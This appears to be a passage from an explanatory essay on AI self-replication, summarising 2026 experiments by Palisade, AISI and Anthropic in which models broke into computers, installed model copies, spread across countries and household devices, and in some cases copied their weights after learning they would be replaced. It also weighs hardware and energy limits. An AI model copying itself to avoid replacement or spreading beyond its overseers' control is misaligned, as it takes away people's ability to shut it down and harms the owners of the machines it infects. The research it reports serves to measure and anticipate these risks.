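AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate without being told to. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite two experiments that came closer to spontaneous replication. In one, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a group of computers. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they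 would be replaced. The researchers had set up both situations, so it is unclear how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Results from 2026

Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, tested whether AI models could break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. Success rates for the open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 0 to 33 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed one of the open-weight models instead of copying themselves.

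These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs lowers its rate from 33 to 15 per cent.

The Palisade team also started one model on a computer in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a computer in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

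Each target computer had a deliberate weakness and no additional defences. The four machines had the powerful processors used in data centres. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks sending 100 gigabytes to every new victim would attract attention on a company's network. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says people are quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

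*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype from researchers in Canada and Britain that also runs its AI on the computers it infects. It uses their processors to work out how to infect more computers, so it does not depend on an AI company that could cut off its access.

In October 2026, Anthropic examined whether small models could spread through cheap household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and that it ran slowly. In a separate test on eight cloud computers set up to resemble such devices, a larger Chinese model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the full sequence. Anthropic expects them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they keep improving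 at the same rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target computers required no password. The test therefore shows little about how well GLM-5.2 would do against real devices, although many household gadgets are also badly secured.

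Reports differ on how fast Anthropic thinks such a population would grow. Nolan gives a doubling time of a few days, while Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives about a day. Starting from one device, it would take twenty doublings to infect about a million, or 20 days at one doubling a day and two months at one every three days. Slammer spread in minutes, but it used a single flaw, and fixing that flaw protected a machine from it permanently. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* notes that an AI worm could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, and that there would be no central place to switch it off.

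Small models also did better when earlier copies had left them notes. Their success rate at one installation task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent later. Unlike von Neumann's machine, an AI system can write what it has learned into the files it passes on, so later copies can improve without waiting for a beneficial mutation.

Some AI companies have nevertheless reduced the role of self-replication in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a reason for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from the relevant list of thresholds. OpenAI made it a research topic, so it no longer determines whether the company releases a model.

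### Copying information and building hardware

A worm carries nearly all the instructions it needs, so its closure in information is high, though it relies on software already on the computers it infects. Its closure in materials and energy is almost zero because it cannot make a processor or generate electricity. The Slammer worm infected 75,000 computers without adding to the number of computers in the world.

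The Palisade model took about 54 minutes to make each copy. If every copy had kept making others at that rate, ten doublings would have taken nine hours and needed more than a thousand powerful computers. But an advanced chip takes about three months to make, and the factory that makes it takes years to build. Once copies had filled every suitable computer they could reach, their numbers could grow only as fast as people built more computers.

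Large models would fill the available hardware sooner. If each copy needed 15 television boxes, a million infected boxes would hold only about 67,000 copies.

Some AI agents are much easier to copy because they keep only their instructions and memories in their own files and rent the model from a company. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts these files at about 50 kilobytes, one two-millionth of 100 gigabytes. But such an agent depends on the company for its intelligence, a "vitamin" like the chips NASA's lunar factory might have imported, and the company can stop the agent by closing its account.

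Software also takes very little of what living things need. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts. Photosynthesis uses about 3,000 times as much power. A worm that took over every data centre could severely damage hospitals, banks and power grids, but it would not deprive plants of light or carbon dioxide. If it caused the power grid to collapse, it would stop running too.

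A program that earned money could rent computers, which would give people a reason to build more. Those people would become part of the program's reproductive system, as bees are part of the clover's in Butler's example. RepliBench tests early versions of the abilities this would require. But the program could grow this way only if suppliers were willing to sell to it.

### Whether software needs intelligence to spread

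Worms are good evidence that software can spread without intelligence. Slammer had none, and it doubled hundreds of times as fast as the Palisade model could copy itself. Intelligence slows a program's spread because the model's weights take so long to send. Sending 100 gigabytes takes more than two hours at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a fast home connection.

Intelligence lets self-copying software keep spreading when conditions change. A simple worm stops spreading once people repair the flaw it uses. An AI system might find another flaw or move to a different kind of device, which would increase the number of machines it could occupy and make it harder to remove. Digital Trends reports that a small model managed to run on eight of nine types of hardware in Anthropic's tests. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, so greater ability does not necessarily favour the worm.

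The improvement in test scores shows that AI systems are becoming able to work out how to copy themselves without a programmer. This matters most when a worm reaches a computer its designer did not expect. The scores do not show that self-replication requires intelligence, because a programmer could have written in advance the steps that models work out in the tests.

To displace life, software would have to obtain materials and energy without human help, which takes much more ability than copying itself. It would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, or direct robots that could. Davidson and Hadshar's robot economy could do this, but it depends on AI that can replace human workers in almost every job.
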